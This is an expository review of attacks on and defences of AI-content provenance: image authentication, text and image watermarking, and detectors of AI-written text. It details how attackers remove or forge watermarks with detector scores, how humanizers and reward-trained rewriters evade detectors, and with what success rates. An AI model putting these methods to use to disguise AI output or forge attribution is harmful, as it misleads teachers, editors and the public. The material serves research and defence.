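The best counterexample comes from image authentication. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) built an index that either certifies an image as authentic or abstains.

The method relies on the fact that image generators reproduce generated images more faithfully than real photographs. The software runs a generator backwards to estimate the input that would have produced the image, then runs it forwards to make a reconstruction. It combines four measures of similarity between the two images, from individual pixels to overall meaning, into a number s. The authenticity index is

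a = 1 / (1 + e^(0.9s)),

so a faithful reconstruction gives an index near 0. The software certifies the image only if the index reaches a threshold for every generator tested. Otherwise it abstains and shows a reconstruction as evidence that someone could have generated the image.

Hashmi and colleagues set each generator's "safety threshold" so that at most 1% of the generated images used for calibration would pass. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this threshold was 0.0365. They then altered the calibration images to raise each image's index as far as possible, and set a stricter "security threshold" of 0.038.

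The index was tested against an attacker who knew the method, the generators and the thresholds. The attacker generated 100 images from one prompt and kept the one with the highest index, 0.0148. Scoring the 100 images took 19.5 minutes on one graphics processor. Direct optimisation, restricted to changes too small to notice, raised the index only to 0.0154, closing less than 3% of the gap to the safety threshold. Changes of the same maximum size cut the accuracy of twenty other detectors to below 2%.

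Hashmi and colleagues say that the result covers only one prompt, 100 candidates and one limit on the size of the changes, and that it does not establish robustness against larger searches or other optimisation methods. An attacker with unlimited computing power could keep searching until an image passed. The security threshold covers only the kind of attack used to set it, and edits such as splicing two images together could raise the index. A certificate also does not cover private generators that the software cannot run backwards.

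The search may have been a weaker attack than it sounds. About 1% of generated images exceed the safety threshold and get through without any attack. If 100 images varied as much as the calibration images, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through. Images from a single prompt resemble each other, so an attacker who tried many prompts might do much better. The optimiser also used an approximation of the index, and might have done better with a more exact one. In a separate test, random noise stronger than the optimiser's limit allowed raised the index to 0.0366, just above the safety threshold.

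### Why the index held when other scores gave way

Reconstruction alone does not explain the difference, because two of the twenty detectors that failed, AEROBLADE and FIRE, also measure how well a model can reconstruct an image. But they label every image real or fake, so an attacker can make them mistake real images for fake or fake ones for real, while the index can make only one kind of false claim. An attacker who alters a real photograph can force the index to abstain, but Hashmi and colleagues do not count that as an error, so the comparison somewhat favors the index.

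Another difference is that a low index leaves an image uncertified, whereas a low score from a perplexity filter or an injection detector lets the text through. Fluent text attacks often start with a low score, but an attacker has to raise the index to a threshold that most generated images start well below. Hashmi and colleagues had already adjusted that threshold for one kind of attack, while Biswas's thresholds came from harmless prompts alone.

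This protection depends on abstaining very often. Of 3,000 unverified images from Reddit, only 61 reached the safety threshold for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while 1,116 reached the lower threshold for a generator from 2022. Some of the uncertified images were probably AI-made, but many real photographs would go uncertified too. A newsroom checking a few important pictures might accept that, along with the 12 seconds each check takes per generator, but a chatbot cannot withhold approval from 98% of its users' messages.

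The index has also been tested with much less searching than the older scores. The windowed perplexity filter stopped most attacks in its first adaptive test, which used a far larger search than the index's tests did. About six months later, Kim and colleagues got past a perplexity filter.

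## What does a public watermark detector give away?

A watermark detector has an easier task than a safety classifier, because the AI provider chose the pattern that the detector looks for. Watermarks are becoming common. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, and about 190 signatories have joined a code of practice on how to do it. A watermark is of little use to a teacher or a newspaper that cannot check for it, but anyone who can check can also test whether an attempt to remove or forge it has worked.

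### How software writes and tests a text watermark

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally uses a random number to pick one. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed calculating that number from a secret key and the tokens immediately before the one being picked. Anthropic compares the idea to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as good as random, but someone who knows pi can check a record of the game against the digits.

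Aaronson's method, which *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) calls exponential minimum sampling, is better known as Gumbel-max sampling. The software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function. This gives each candidate token v a number r(v) between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. If p(v) is the model's probability for v, the software picks the token with the largest value of

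r(v)^(1/p(v)).

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. If the key produces 0.5 for "grey" and 0.7 for "overcast", the software calculates 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32 for "grey" and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41 for "overcast", and writes "overcast" because it has the higher value. After other words the numbers would be different, and the software might choose "grey".

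Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model intended. The chance that v's value is below y is y^p(v), and the probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − p(v), so the chance that v has the largest value is

∫ p(v) · y^(p(v)−1) · y^(1−p(v)) dy = p(v), with y running from 0 to 1.

Researchers call such a watermark non-distortionary. The green-list watermark is distortionary, because it favours green words.

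To test a text, the detector uses the key to recompute r for each token x_t and adds up

S = Σ −log(1 − r(x_t)).

In a text written without the key, the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each term averages 1, so a text of n tokens scores about n, give or take √n. A text of 200 tokens would score about 200, give or take 14, and a threshold of 247 would flag about one such text in 1,000. Watermarked text scores higher because the software favoured tokens with a large r. If the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step, each term would average 1.5 and a watermarked text of 200 tokens would score about 300.

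If the model is certain of the next token, the key has no influence and the term averages 1, just as in unmarked text. Anthropic's example is Newton's "Principia", after which the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Factual passages, computer code and text that a model has only proofread therefore carry little watermark.

Editing also weakens the signal. A changed token gets a new r unrelated to the key's original choice, and so do the next few tokens, because the software calculated their r values from the words before them. OpenAI announced its own text watermark in October 2026, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the technology as early and significantly limited. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, and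 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

### SynthID-Text and image watermarks

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, a version of which Anthropic uses for Claude, is also non-distortionary but picks tokens by tournament. In each round, the key marks every token in the vocabulary with a 0 or a 1. Candidates sampled from the model's probabilities are paired, and a token marked 1 beats a token marked 0. The detector adds up the marks each token in the text would have had in every round. With 30 rounds, an unwatermarked token averages a total of 15, and a tournament winner tends to have more.

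*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google watermarks images, which have no sequence of word choices to influence. Google trains two neural networks. The first makes small, invisible changes to a finished image, and the second recognises those changes, even after everyday alterations such as compression. Because the watermark is added after generation, it works with any image generator. By the time of the paper, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

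### What attackers gain at each level of access

Watermark researchers had long assumed that a public detector would help attackers, but had not measured by how much. Milis and colleagues measured this in October 2026, using their own copies of several watermarks. To test removal, they generated 1,000 answers of about 360 tokens each with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. To test forgery, they started from 1,000 answers written by people. They set the detector's false positive rate at one in 1,000. The attacker either had a small language model rephrase the whole text or replaced up to a tenth of it word by word.

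| Watermark with one key | Attack | No detector | Verdicts | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel-max | Removal by word edits | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Gumbel-max | Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Gumbel-max | Forgery by word edits | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Green list | Removal by rephrasing | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
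| Green list | Removal by word edits | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Green list | Forgery by rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Green list | Forgery by word edits | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Keeping the detector secret does little to stop an attacker who is willing to rephrase the whole text, since that usually removes the watermark. An attacker who can see the detector's verdicts mainly uses them to decide when to stop. Seeing verdicts raised the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points for these two watermarks, and the attacker had to change the text slightly less.

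Detector scores matter much more to an attacker who wants to keep the original wording. Word edits removed the Gumbel-max watermark from 1.5% of texts when the attacker had no detector and from 72.2% when the attacker had token scores. The green-list watermark was harder to remove with these edits but easier to remove by rephrasing.

Token scores had an even larger effect on forgery. Without scores, forgers could make almost no human-written text look watermarked. A forger who sees only verdicts has to wait for a false positive, which would take about 1,000 independent texts on average at this threshold. Token scores raised the success rate to as much as 78.6%. Milis and colleagues conclude that this rules out releasing a fully transparent detector.

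They did not report separate success rates for a detector that returns a p-value for the whole text. They argue that it would behave much like a detector that returns token scores, because an attacker can estimate those scores from the p-values. The estimates take at least twice as many queries and are noisier for edits in the middle of a text.

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, supports this view. It tested detection interfaces that returned one score for each text submitted. In the watermark-removal attacks, the attacker could also see the model's five most likely tokens at each step, which some commercial interfaces provided.

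| Watermark | Removal | Queries per token | Forgery | Queries per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 2.42 | 98% | 2.95 |
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 96% | 2.66 | 98% | 2.96 |
| Exp (keyed sampling) | 96% | 1.55 | 85% | 2.89 |

At these rates, forging the green-list watermark in a text of 200 tokens takes about 590 queries. Removal did not noticeably harm the writing. For the green-list watermark, it lowered the median detection score to 1.43, far below the threshold of 4, while perplexity stayed about the same. The forgery rates are higher than those of Milis and colleagues partly because Pang and colleagues let the attacker compose a new text freely, while Milis and colleagues made the attacker keep the meaning of an existing one.

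Publishing scores or p-values is therefore much riskier for a provider than publishing only verdicts. This conflicts with the advice in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* to disclose the score.

### Adding noise to the score

Pang and colleagues proposed a defence meant to let detectors publish scores without helping forgers. It borrows from differential privacy, a set of methods for releasing statistics without revealing any one person's data. The detector adds enough random noise to the score to hide the effect of changing a single token.

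For the green-list watermark, the largest possible effect of one changed token is

Δ = (h + 1) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where T is the number of tokens, γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list and h is the number of earlier tokens that determine the list. The h + 1 appears because a changed token can alter its own colour and those of the next h tokens. With T = 200, γ = 0.5 and h = 1, one change moves the score by at most 0.28. The noise is proportional to Δ, so longer texts get less of it.

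Pang and colleagues calculate the noise from the submitted text and a secret key, so the same text always gets the same noise. Repeating a query therefore reveals nothing new, and attackers can't average out the noise as Lowd and Meek expected them to do with spam filters.

In their test on the green-list watermark, the noise lowered the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2% and the success rate of forgery from 98% to 0%. However, the attacker had not adapted the method to the noise. Pang and colleagues point out that an attacker could change several tokens at once to produce a larger effect, though this would take many more queries. They also found the defence less effective against removal, because even nearly random word choices tend to remove a watermark.

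### Publishing one of two keys

Milis and colleagues propose a different compromise, in which the provider publishes half of the watermark. They build on *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark from Meta that picks one of two keys at random for each token. Meta added the second key to restore variety, since Gumbel-max sampling with a single key always continues the same text the same way.

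In the split-key scheme, the public detector uses one key and the provider keeps the other. Nobody can tell from a finished text which key chose which token, so the provider scores every token under both keys and combines the totals:

S_full = ½ · S_public + ½ · S_private.

The provider also calculates the gap between them,

T = S_public − S_private.

If nobody has tampered with the text, the gap between the public and private scores averages zero. An attacker who uses the public detector to remove the watermark lowers the public score more than the private one. A forger raises the public score without changing the private one.

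To decide whether a gap is suspicious, the software randomly swaps each token's two scores or leaves them alone. It repeats this 50,000 times and counts how often the new gap is at least as large as the real one. Suppose a text had only ten tokens and the public score was the lower one on all ten. Only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of swaps gives a gap that large in that direction, so the p-value would be about 0.001.

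The provider first uses the combined score to test whether the text is watermarked. A second test then checks for removal if the text appears unmarked, or for forgery if it appears marked. Each test has a false positive rate of one in 1,000, so an innocent human-written text has about a two in 1,000 chance of being flagged by either test.

The next table shows the results of attacks that replaced individual words. "Public" is the share of attacks that evaded the public detector, and "final" is the share that also got past both of the provider's tests.

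| Words changed | Removal, no detector: final | Removal, token scores: public | Removal, token scores: final | Forgery, token scores: public | Forgery, token scores: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1% | 36.6% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 91.5% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 99.8% | 32.4% | 56.3% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 26.9% | 99.9% | 2.9% | 99.3% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

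Small edits often left enough of the private signal for the first test to detect, and large edits created a gap that the second test detected, so attackers did best with edits of intermediate size. When attackers tried to remove the watermark, the public scores helped those who changed a tenth of the words or less and hurt those who changed more. The scores also hurt attackers who rephrased the text. In one typical setting, attackers with token scores fooled the public detector every time, but only 63.4% of their texts passed the private tests, compared with 81.7% for attackers who had no detector.

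The gap test misses almost all text rephrased without a detector, because such rephrasing weakens both signals equally. In the main experiments, the gap test flagged at most 0.4% of such texts that had passed the first test. It can also miss attackers who have token scores but rephrase with a model that divides words into tokens differently. One such model succeeded 95.1% of the time with the scores and 99.1% without them.

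Milis and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they tested attackers who knew about the gap test and tried to keep the gap small. When these attackers could see token scores, their best forgery by word edits passed both tests 44.7% of the time. Their best removal by rephrasing succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% without a detector. Attackers who saw only verdicts gained very little from knowing about the test. At best, they matched an uninformed attacker's success with slightly fewer changes to the text.

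The split also weakens the watermark. The public detector missed 9.0% of untouched watermarked texts, while the combined test missed 1.7%. Given only the first 100 tokens, the public detector caught 24.6% and the combined test caught 57.7%. Even rephrasing without a detector succeeded more often with two keys (82.0%) than with one (70.4%).

When attackers with token scores changed a fifth of the words, removal passed both tests 1.4% of the time in English and 63.9% in Hindi, where the watermark was already much weaker. These figures come from about 70 texts per language.

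The private tests protect the provider more than the public. In one experiment, attackers who saw only verdicts and could change up to 40% of the words got 99.1% of texts past the public detector but 10.3% past the private tests. A teacher using the public detector would have cleared nearly all of these texts. A company falsely blamed for a defamatory sentence might be able to show that the watermark was forged, but by then readers would already have checked the sentence and found it "watermarked". Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the private tests to social media platforms, regulators and plagiarism checkers, which would reduce this problem but bring back the need for trusted access.

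Their results support a public detector that returns verdicts. The case for publishing scores is much weaker, because a careful forger could succeed nearly half the time even with split keys.

### Forgery without a detector

The near-zero forgery rates for attackers without access to a detector apply only to human-written text. Someone who wants to misattribute a statement to an AI provider can also take one of the provider's watermarked answers and change a few words. Pang and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing. It takes one query to the chatbot and none to the detector.

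They found that a 200-token text could typically absorb at least 40 toxic tokens and still count as watermarked. In another test, they made small edits that changed the meaning of watermarked answers, and 94% of the edited answers still scored above the detection threshold. They read 100 of these and judged 92 to be fluent and wrong.

This problem follows from robustness, because a watermark that survives harmless corrections will also survive the addition of "not". No detector setting can separate the two kinds of edit. Split keys should not help either, because edits made without the public detector affect both signals alike. A detected watermark is therefore evidence that a model produced some earlier version of the text, but it cannot show that the model wrote a particular sentence. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the help page for a detector still in private preview,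 makes a similar point.

Attackers can also learn a watermark's pattern from a large collection of a model's answers. Pang and colleagues used 2.2 million tokens from a model with one watermark key to forge its green-list watermark 91% of the time. Forgery succeeded 13% of the time with three keys and close to 0% with more than seven. But the extra keys made the watermark easier to remove, because their effects cancel out over many answers to the same prompt. Removal succeeded 36.2% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with more than seven.

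How easily an attacker can forge a watermark also depends on how many earlier tokens feed into the pseudorandom function. In tests by Milis and colleagues, an attacker who learned the pattern from a collection of watermarked text could forge most texts when the function used two earlier tokens, but at most 3% when it used three. A longer context makes the watermark somewhat less robust, because each edit disturbs more of the tokens that follow.

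### Image watermarks, new and old

Gowal and colleagues list evasion, forgery, copying the model and extracting its secrets among the threats to SynthID-Image. How much each threat matters depends on what Google makes available. For example, an outsider who can query the detector can search for ways to evade it, but a customer who receives only the watermarking software cannot directly test whether they have removed a watermark. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the most important attacks "as difficult and expensive as possible".

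Some of its measures concern the watermark, such as varying it enough between images to make a surrogate hard to train. Others concern access, such as limiting queries per second. Query limits can conflict with another of Google's goals. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to check most of the content that people share online, so a detector may have to run far more often than the software that adds the watermarks. Lee and Chang (2026) report in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* that Google has since opened SynthID detection to the public. They also mention a popular open-source imitation of the detector.

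In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) argue that modern neural image watermarks have no real equivalent of a key. The secret is the network itself, so removing or copying the watermark becomes trivial once the detector is public. By contrast, everything about a Gumbel-max detector except its key can be public, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

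Gesny and Giboulot compared two modern systems, Videoseal and TrustMark, with Broken Arrows, the scheme from the 2007 watermarking contest. Broken Arrows reduces an image to a list of 128 numbers, using a secret calculation, and measures the angle θ between this list r and a secret direction k:

cos θ = |r · k| / (|r| |k|).

The detector flags an image if its angle to the secret direction is small enough, so the flagged region is a cone around that direction. The width of the cone determines the false positive rate. A neural detector's region has an irregular shape learned from examples, with many blind spots close to watermarked images.

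The researchers used 200 photographs and set all three detectors to flag about one unmarked image in a million. They also made the three watermarks equally strong, changing pixels by about 0.8% of the brightness range. The attackers then tried to remove the watermarks with as little further change to the images as possible.

Attackers with full knowledge of the detector could remove the modern watermarks with changes of about 0.1% of the brightness range, less than the smallest step most image files can store. Removing Broken Arrows took changes of about 1%, even though the researchers had given the attacker its key. To succeed every time with only the detector's verdicts on 2,000 queries, attackers had to change images marked by Broken Arrows more than five times as much as images with the modern watermarks.

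Attackers without access to the detector found all three watermarks harder to attack and had to change pixels by at least 3%. Against these attackers, Videoseal was slightly more robust than Broken Arrows, and TrustMark was the weakest. Broken Arrows also did worse than Videoseal against some heavier alterations guided by a substitute detector.

The comparison suggests that neural watermarks lost a good deal of security under search and gained little robustness. But it leaves out cropping and rotation, which are common online and which modern systems usually handle. It also leaves out SynthID-Image and the messages of 100 or more bits that modern systems can carry.

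### What the proofs rule out and what they allow

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) proved that no watermark can withstand every attacker who can do two things: tell whether an output is still good, and make random changes that often keep it good and could eventually lead to almost any other good output. A detector with a low false positive rate flags very few of the good outputs that someone could produce without the key. After enough random changes, the output is therefore almost certain not to be flagged, even if the detector is secret.

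The second assumption is more doubtful. A short factual answer may have few good phrasings, and random changes might not lead from one to another, though such answers carry little watermark anyway. The theorem does not establish how many changes the attacker needs, and the original method was slow. Gesny and Giboulot found that it was inefficient for images and tended to change their content, so they tested a simplified version, which was one of the more effective attacks on Broken Arrows. For text, the high success rates of plain rephrasing suggest that attackers already have most of what the theorem requires.

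The theorem is about removal, so a public detector might still be safe from forgery. Digital signatures offer a way to do this. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key that is useless for making new signatures. A watermark that hides a signature in the text could have a completely public detector.

However, a signature cannot be partly valid, and ordinary editing breaks it. According to Milis and colleagues, existing schemes either work only if an unbroken stretch of the original text survives or are impractical to build for text with few free word choices. They conclude that no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. Pang and colleagues suggest using a fragile signature alongside a robust watermark. An intact signature would show that nobody had altered the text, and if someone had, the watermark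 would still give some evidence of its origin.

Lee and Chang's October 2026 proof concerns attackers who try to remove a watermark and can query the detector. It applies to image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which start from a list of random numbers (16,384 in version 2.1). An image can be watermarked by setting the signs of these numbers according to a secret codeword. The detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting numbers and checks whether enough of their signs match the codeword.

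Without the key, the codeword looks random, so nobody can tell a marked image from an unmarked one. But an attacker who knows that the signs carry the watermark can remove it with smaller changes than random noise would need. An earlier defence hid the signs by multiplying the whole list by a secret matrix, which amounts to a rotation in 16,384 dimensions. Its security proof assumed that the attacker had no access to a detector.

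Lee and Chang showed that an attacker who can send a large batch of queries can work out the rotation. Because the rotation never changes, working it out once is enough to attack every later image. The number of queries needed for full recovery is at least roughly the square of the number of dimensions, or about 270 million for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which they consider prohibitive. But their practical version of the attack still did significantly better than guessing.

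Their own scheme gives each image a rotation of its own:

1. The software draws a fresh random number for the image and encodes it in the signs of the first half of the list, using an error-correcting code.
2. It sets the signs of the second half to a pattern calculated from the random number and a key, then applies a one-time rotation to that half.
3. It applies a permanent secret rotation to the whole list.

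The detector undoes the permanent rotation and reads the random number from the first half. It then uses that number to undo the one-time rotation and check the second half.

The first half must tolerate slightly more errors than the second. For a list of d numbers, the proof requires the two error tolerances to differ by more than √(ln d · ln ln d / d), or about 3.7 percentage points when d is 16,384. An attacker who does not know the rotations will then almost always break the second half before the first. The detector's answers therefore reveal almost nothing about the permanent rotation, and whatever they reveal about the one-time rotation does not help the attacker with the next image.

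Lee and Chang prove that for changes of any size ε,

Pr[attacker succeeds with size ε] − Pr[random noise succeeds with size √2 · ε] ≤ a negligible amount.

The factor √2 arises because random noise spreads evenly over both halves, while an attacker might learn to put the whole change into one. To affect that half as much, random noise needs twice the squared size, so it must be √2 times as large. Lee and Chang show that no smaller factor would be enough.

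The guarantee is relative, so an attacker can still remove the watermark if modest random noise already does. It also depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it covers only queries sent in advance as a batch. In most of the searches described so far, the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. Lee and Chang argue that batches are the more realistic threat, because attackers can spread them over many accounts to get around query limits.

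Lee and Chang's result does not contradict *Watermarks in the Sand*, because it compares attacks by how much they change the image, while the earlier theorem lets the attacker move as far from the original as they like. The result does not cover an attacker who has another model redraw the whole picture. Lee and Chang tested their watermark against such attacks but did not prove that it resists them.

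## What happens when rewriting tools are tuned against detectors of AI-made text and images?

A watermark detector recognises only content that a provider marked with its key. To judge anything else, a teacher or an editor needs a detector that looks for traces AI generators leave by accident. Companies now sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to remove those traces, and market them mainly to students.

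### What the scores measure

Most commercial text detectors are trained classifiers. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) describe how their company, Pangram Labs, builds one. For each human document in the training data, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and of the same length, so the classifier can't rely on subject matter. The developers then run the classifier on a large stock of human writing and add its false positives and their mirrors to the training data, which lowers the false positive rate.

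NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference that used Pangram to screen papers, explains that the software divides a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. The score is therefore not the share of words that a model wrote, though it is easy to misread that way. A paper scores 100% if every window has a probability of 0.8, and 0% if every window has a probability of 0.7.

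Other detectors use likelihood statistics. Language models tend to choose words that language models find probable, so AI text usually has low perplexity. But an unusual subject raises the perplexity of any text. Binoculars, an open-source detector, corrects for this by dividing by a second quantity:

B(x) = log PPL(x) / log X-PPL(x).

The cross-perplexity, X-PPL, measures how surprising one model's predictions for the text are to another model. An unusual subject raises both perplexity and cross-perplexity. If a text has a log-perplexity of 2.4 and a log-cross-perplexity of 3.0, the ratio is 0.8, so the words are more predictable than the subject would suggest. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text. Fast-DetectGPT, a similar tool, compares the probability of the words in the text with the probability of other words the model might have chosen in the same places.

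Image forensics relies on physical and mathematical traces of how an image was made. Tiny flaws in a camera's sensor leave the same faint noise pattern in every photograph it takes, and an investigator can measure how strongly an image matches that pattern. Image generators enlarge a small internal representation to full size, which can leave regular patterns in the pixels. Investigators also check whether shadows and perspective fit a single scene. Many newer detectors use a neural network that learns which features to use and returns a probability.

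All these scores measure how closely a work resembles AI output, not who made it. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* notes that a writer who has spent decades learning to write clearly and economically may produce prose that resembles AI text. Some detectors in that test misjudged every human text they received, while Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised the human texts as human.

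### A detector's score as a training reward

Anyone who can see a detector's scores can use them as a reward to train a language model to write text the detector rates as human-written. The attacker then does most of the searching once, during training, instead of starting again with each text.

In the Voight-Kampff task, an open contest held in 2026, some teams build detectors of AI-written text and others try to get text past them. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) call this format "builder-breaker" in *Overview of PAN 2026*. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, could not see the other teams' detectors, so they trained against the scores of a surrogate detector. The number of texts that the surrogate classified as human-written rose from 1 to 65 out of 66 (1.5% to 98.5%).

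These figures count the best of several attempts at each text. With a single attempt, the share was 59.1%. The evasive texts were also worse, with simpler, more repetitive wording and an average length of 374 words, down from 551. Against the contest's unseen detectors, the team's two entries came only sixth and seventh. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model had probably learned to exploit the surrogate rather than to write like a person, as Goodhart's law would predict.

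### Training detectors on rewritten text

Defenders can also train a detector against a rewriting tool. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) trains a detector and a paraphraser together. The paraphraser rewrites AI text to get it past the detector, and the detector then learns from human text, the original AI text and the new paraphrases, which become harder to detect each round.

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than 6 million AI-written texts from 11 models, covering 8 kinds of writing and 11 ways of disguising the text. The twelve detectors tested on it were easy to fool with deliberate disguises, text from an unfamiliar model, or a change in how a model picked its words, although many detectors' makers had claimed accuracies of 99% or more. Public benchmarks also lose some of their value as tests once developers train on them. Masrour and colleagues, for example,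 added a small part of RAID's training data to their own.

Their main addition was text from humanizers. They studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and found that some preserved tone and meaning while others inserted nonsense or invented citations. A language model that compared the original and humanized texts rated the humanized version better 26% of the time for the best group of tools and less than 3% for the worst.

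To build a more robust detector, Masrour and colleagues put both human and AI documents through humanizers and kept the original labels. This kept the classifier from treating signs of humanizing as proof of AI, so it had to find whatever differences between human and AI text remained. Humanized text made up only 0.68% of the data, so they repeated it 18 times as often as the rest. Including output from poor humanizers raised the false positive rate, so they used only the good ones. They then trained a model to evade the detector and report that the detector stayed fairly robust, though the company was testing its own product.

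RADAR no longer detects AI text well. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested it and four other detectors in *Humanized but Still True?*, using 92 passages from US federal agencies. Each passage had an AI-styled rewrite, which an open-weight humanizer then rewrote four times. In the table, AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

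| Detector | AUC, AI rewrites | AUC, humanized text | Humanized text caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 | 8% |
| RoBERTa detector (2019) | 0.435 | 0.661 | 20% |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 | 5% |

RADAR flagged 5% of the humanized text and 5% of the human text, so its flags at that threshold did not help distinguish the two. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between options and gives a probability for each, did much better without special training for the task, but it labeled 24% of the human passages as AI at its natural threshold of 0.5.

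Humanizing the AI rewrites made them easier for the two likelihood detectors to recognise as AI text. The detectors had done very poorly on the unhumanized rewrites, especially those by 2026 models, which they tended to score as more human than the human originals (AUC 0.37 and 0.39). Those rewrites exaggerated a stiff, abstract style and started from human text, so the result doesn't show how the detectors would do on ordinary AI writing.

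### Commercial detectors on disguised text

OpenAI released a free classifier for AI text in January 2023. The company reported that the classifier caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Commercial detectors have become much better since then, at least on plain AI text. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages by well-known writers, all published before ChatGPT, and on AI passages of about 500 words. Some of the AI passages came from a basic request. For others, the model imitated an author's style based on five samples of their work.

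Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two of the same detectors on scientific abstracts. They had a model rewrite each abstract and then ran the rewrites through a humanizer, Undetectable AI. The table gives their results for 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when no author could have used a chatbot.

| Test | Detector | Human text flagged | Undisguised AI text caught | Disguised AI text caught |
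|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, style imitation | Pangram | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Epoch AI, style imitation | GPTZero | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| Epoch AI, style imitation | Originality.ai | 4% | 99.7% | 82% |
| Karr and colleagues, humanizer | Pangram | 0% | 81% | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues, humanizer | GPTZero | 0% | 56% | 4% |

Zero false positives in 306 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so these tests can't confirm the much lower rates that vendors advertise. A larger test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) comes closer to confirming them. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT.

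The undisguised AI texts in the study by Karr and colleagues include human-written abstracts that a model had lightly rewritten. Pangram flagged 64% of these and GPTZero 38%. Both detectors were far more likely to flag an abstract whose author had asked a model to improve the prose than a fully AI-written abstract that had been run through a humanizer. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense.

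The same humanizer, Undetectable AI, did badly in another test. Wang and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's text a 13% probability of being human, the lowest of any tool. Text from the most evasive tool, WriteHuman, averaged 96%. The leaderboard used essays, news articles and marketing copy instead of abstracts, with different detectors and possibly different settings. A tool's success against two detectors on one kind of writing is evidently a poor guide to its performance on other writing or against other detectors. The leaderboard included no human texts, so it can't be used to calculate false positive rates.

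Humanizers also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues checked whether the tools preserved numbers, names and phrases in quotation marks. Every tool on the leaderboard changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, but ten of the 11 tools still made errors in at least 20% of the documents when the researchers counted only numbers and names. Tools that evaded detectors better were not consistently less faithful to the original text.

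Many detectors are less accurate than these commercial ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, BFI, 2025) reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text.

### Keeping up with new models

Even without a humanizer, a detector can fail when a new language model writes differently from the ones in its training data. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts and trained a separate detector on each version. At a false positive rate of 1%, the median detector caught 99.9% of rewrites by the version it was trained on. Detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company usually did well on later ones too, but they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These two models differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors.

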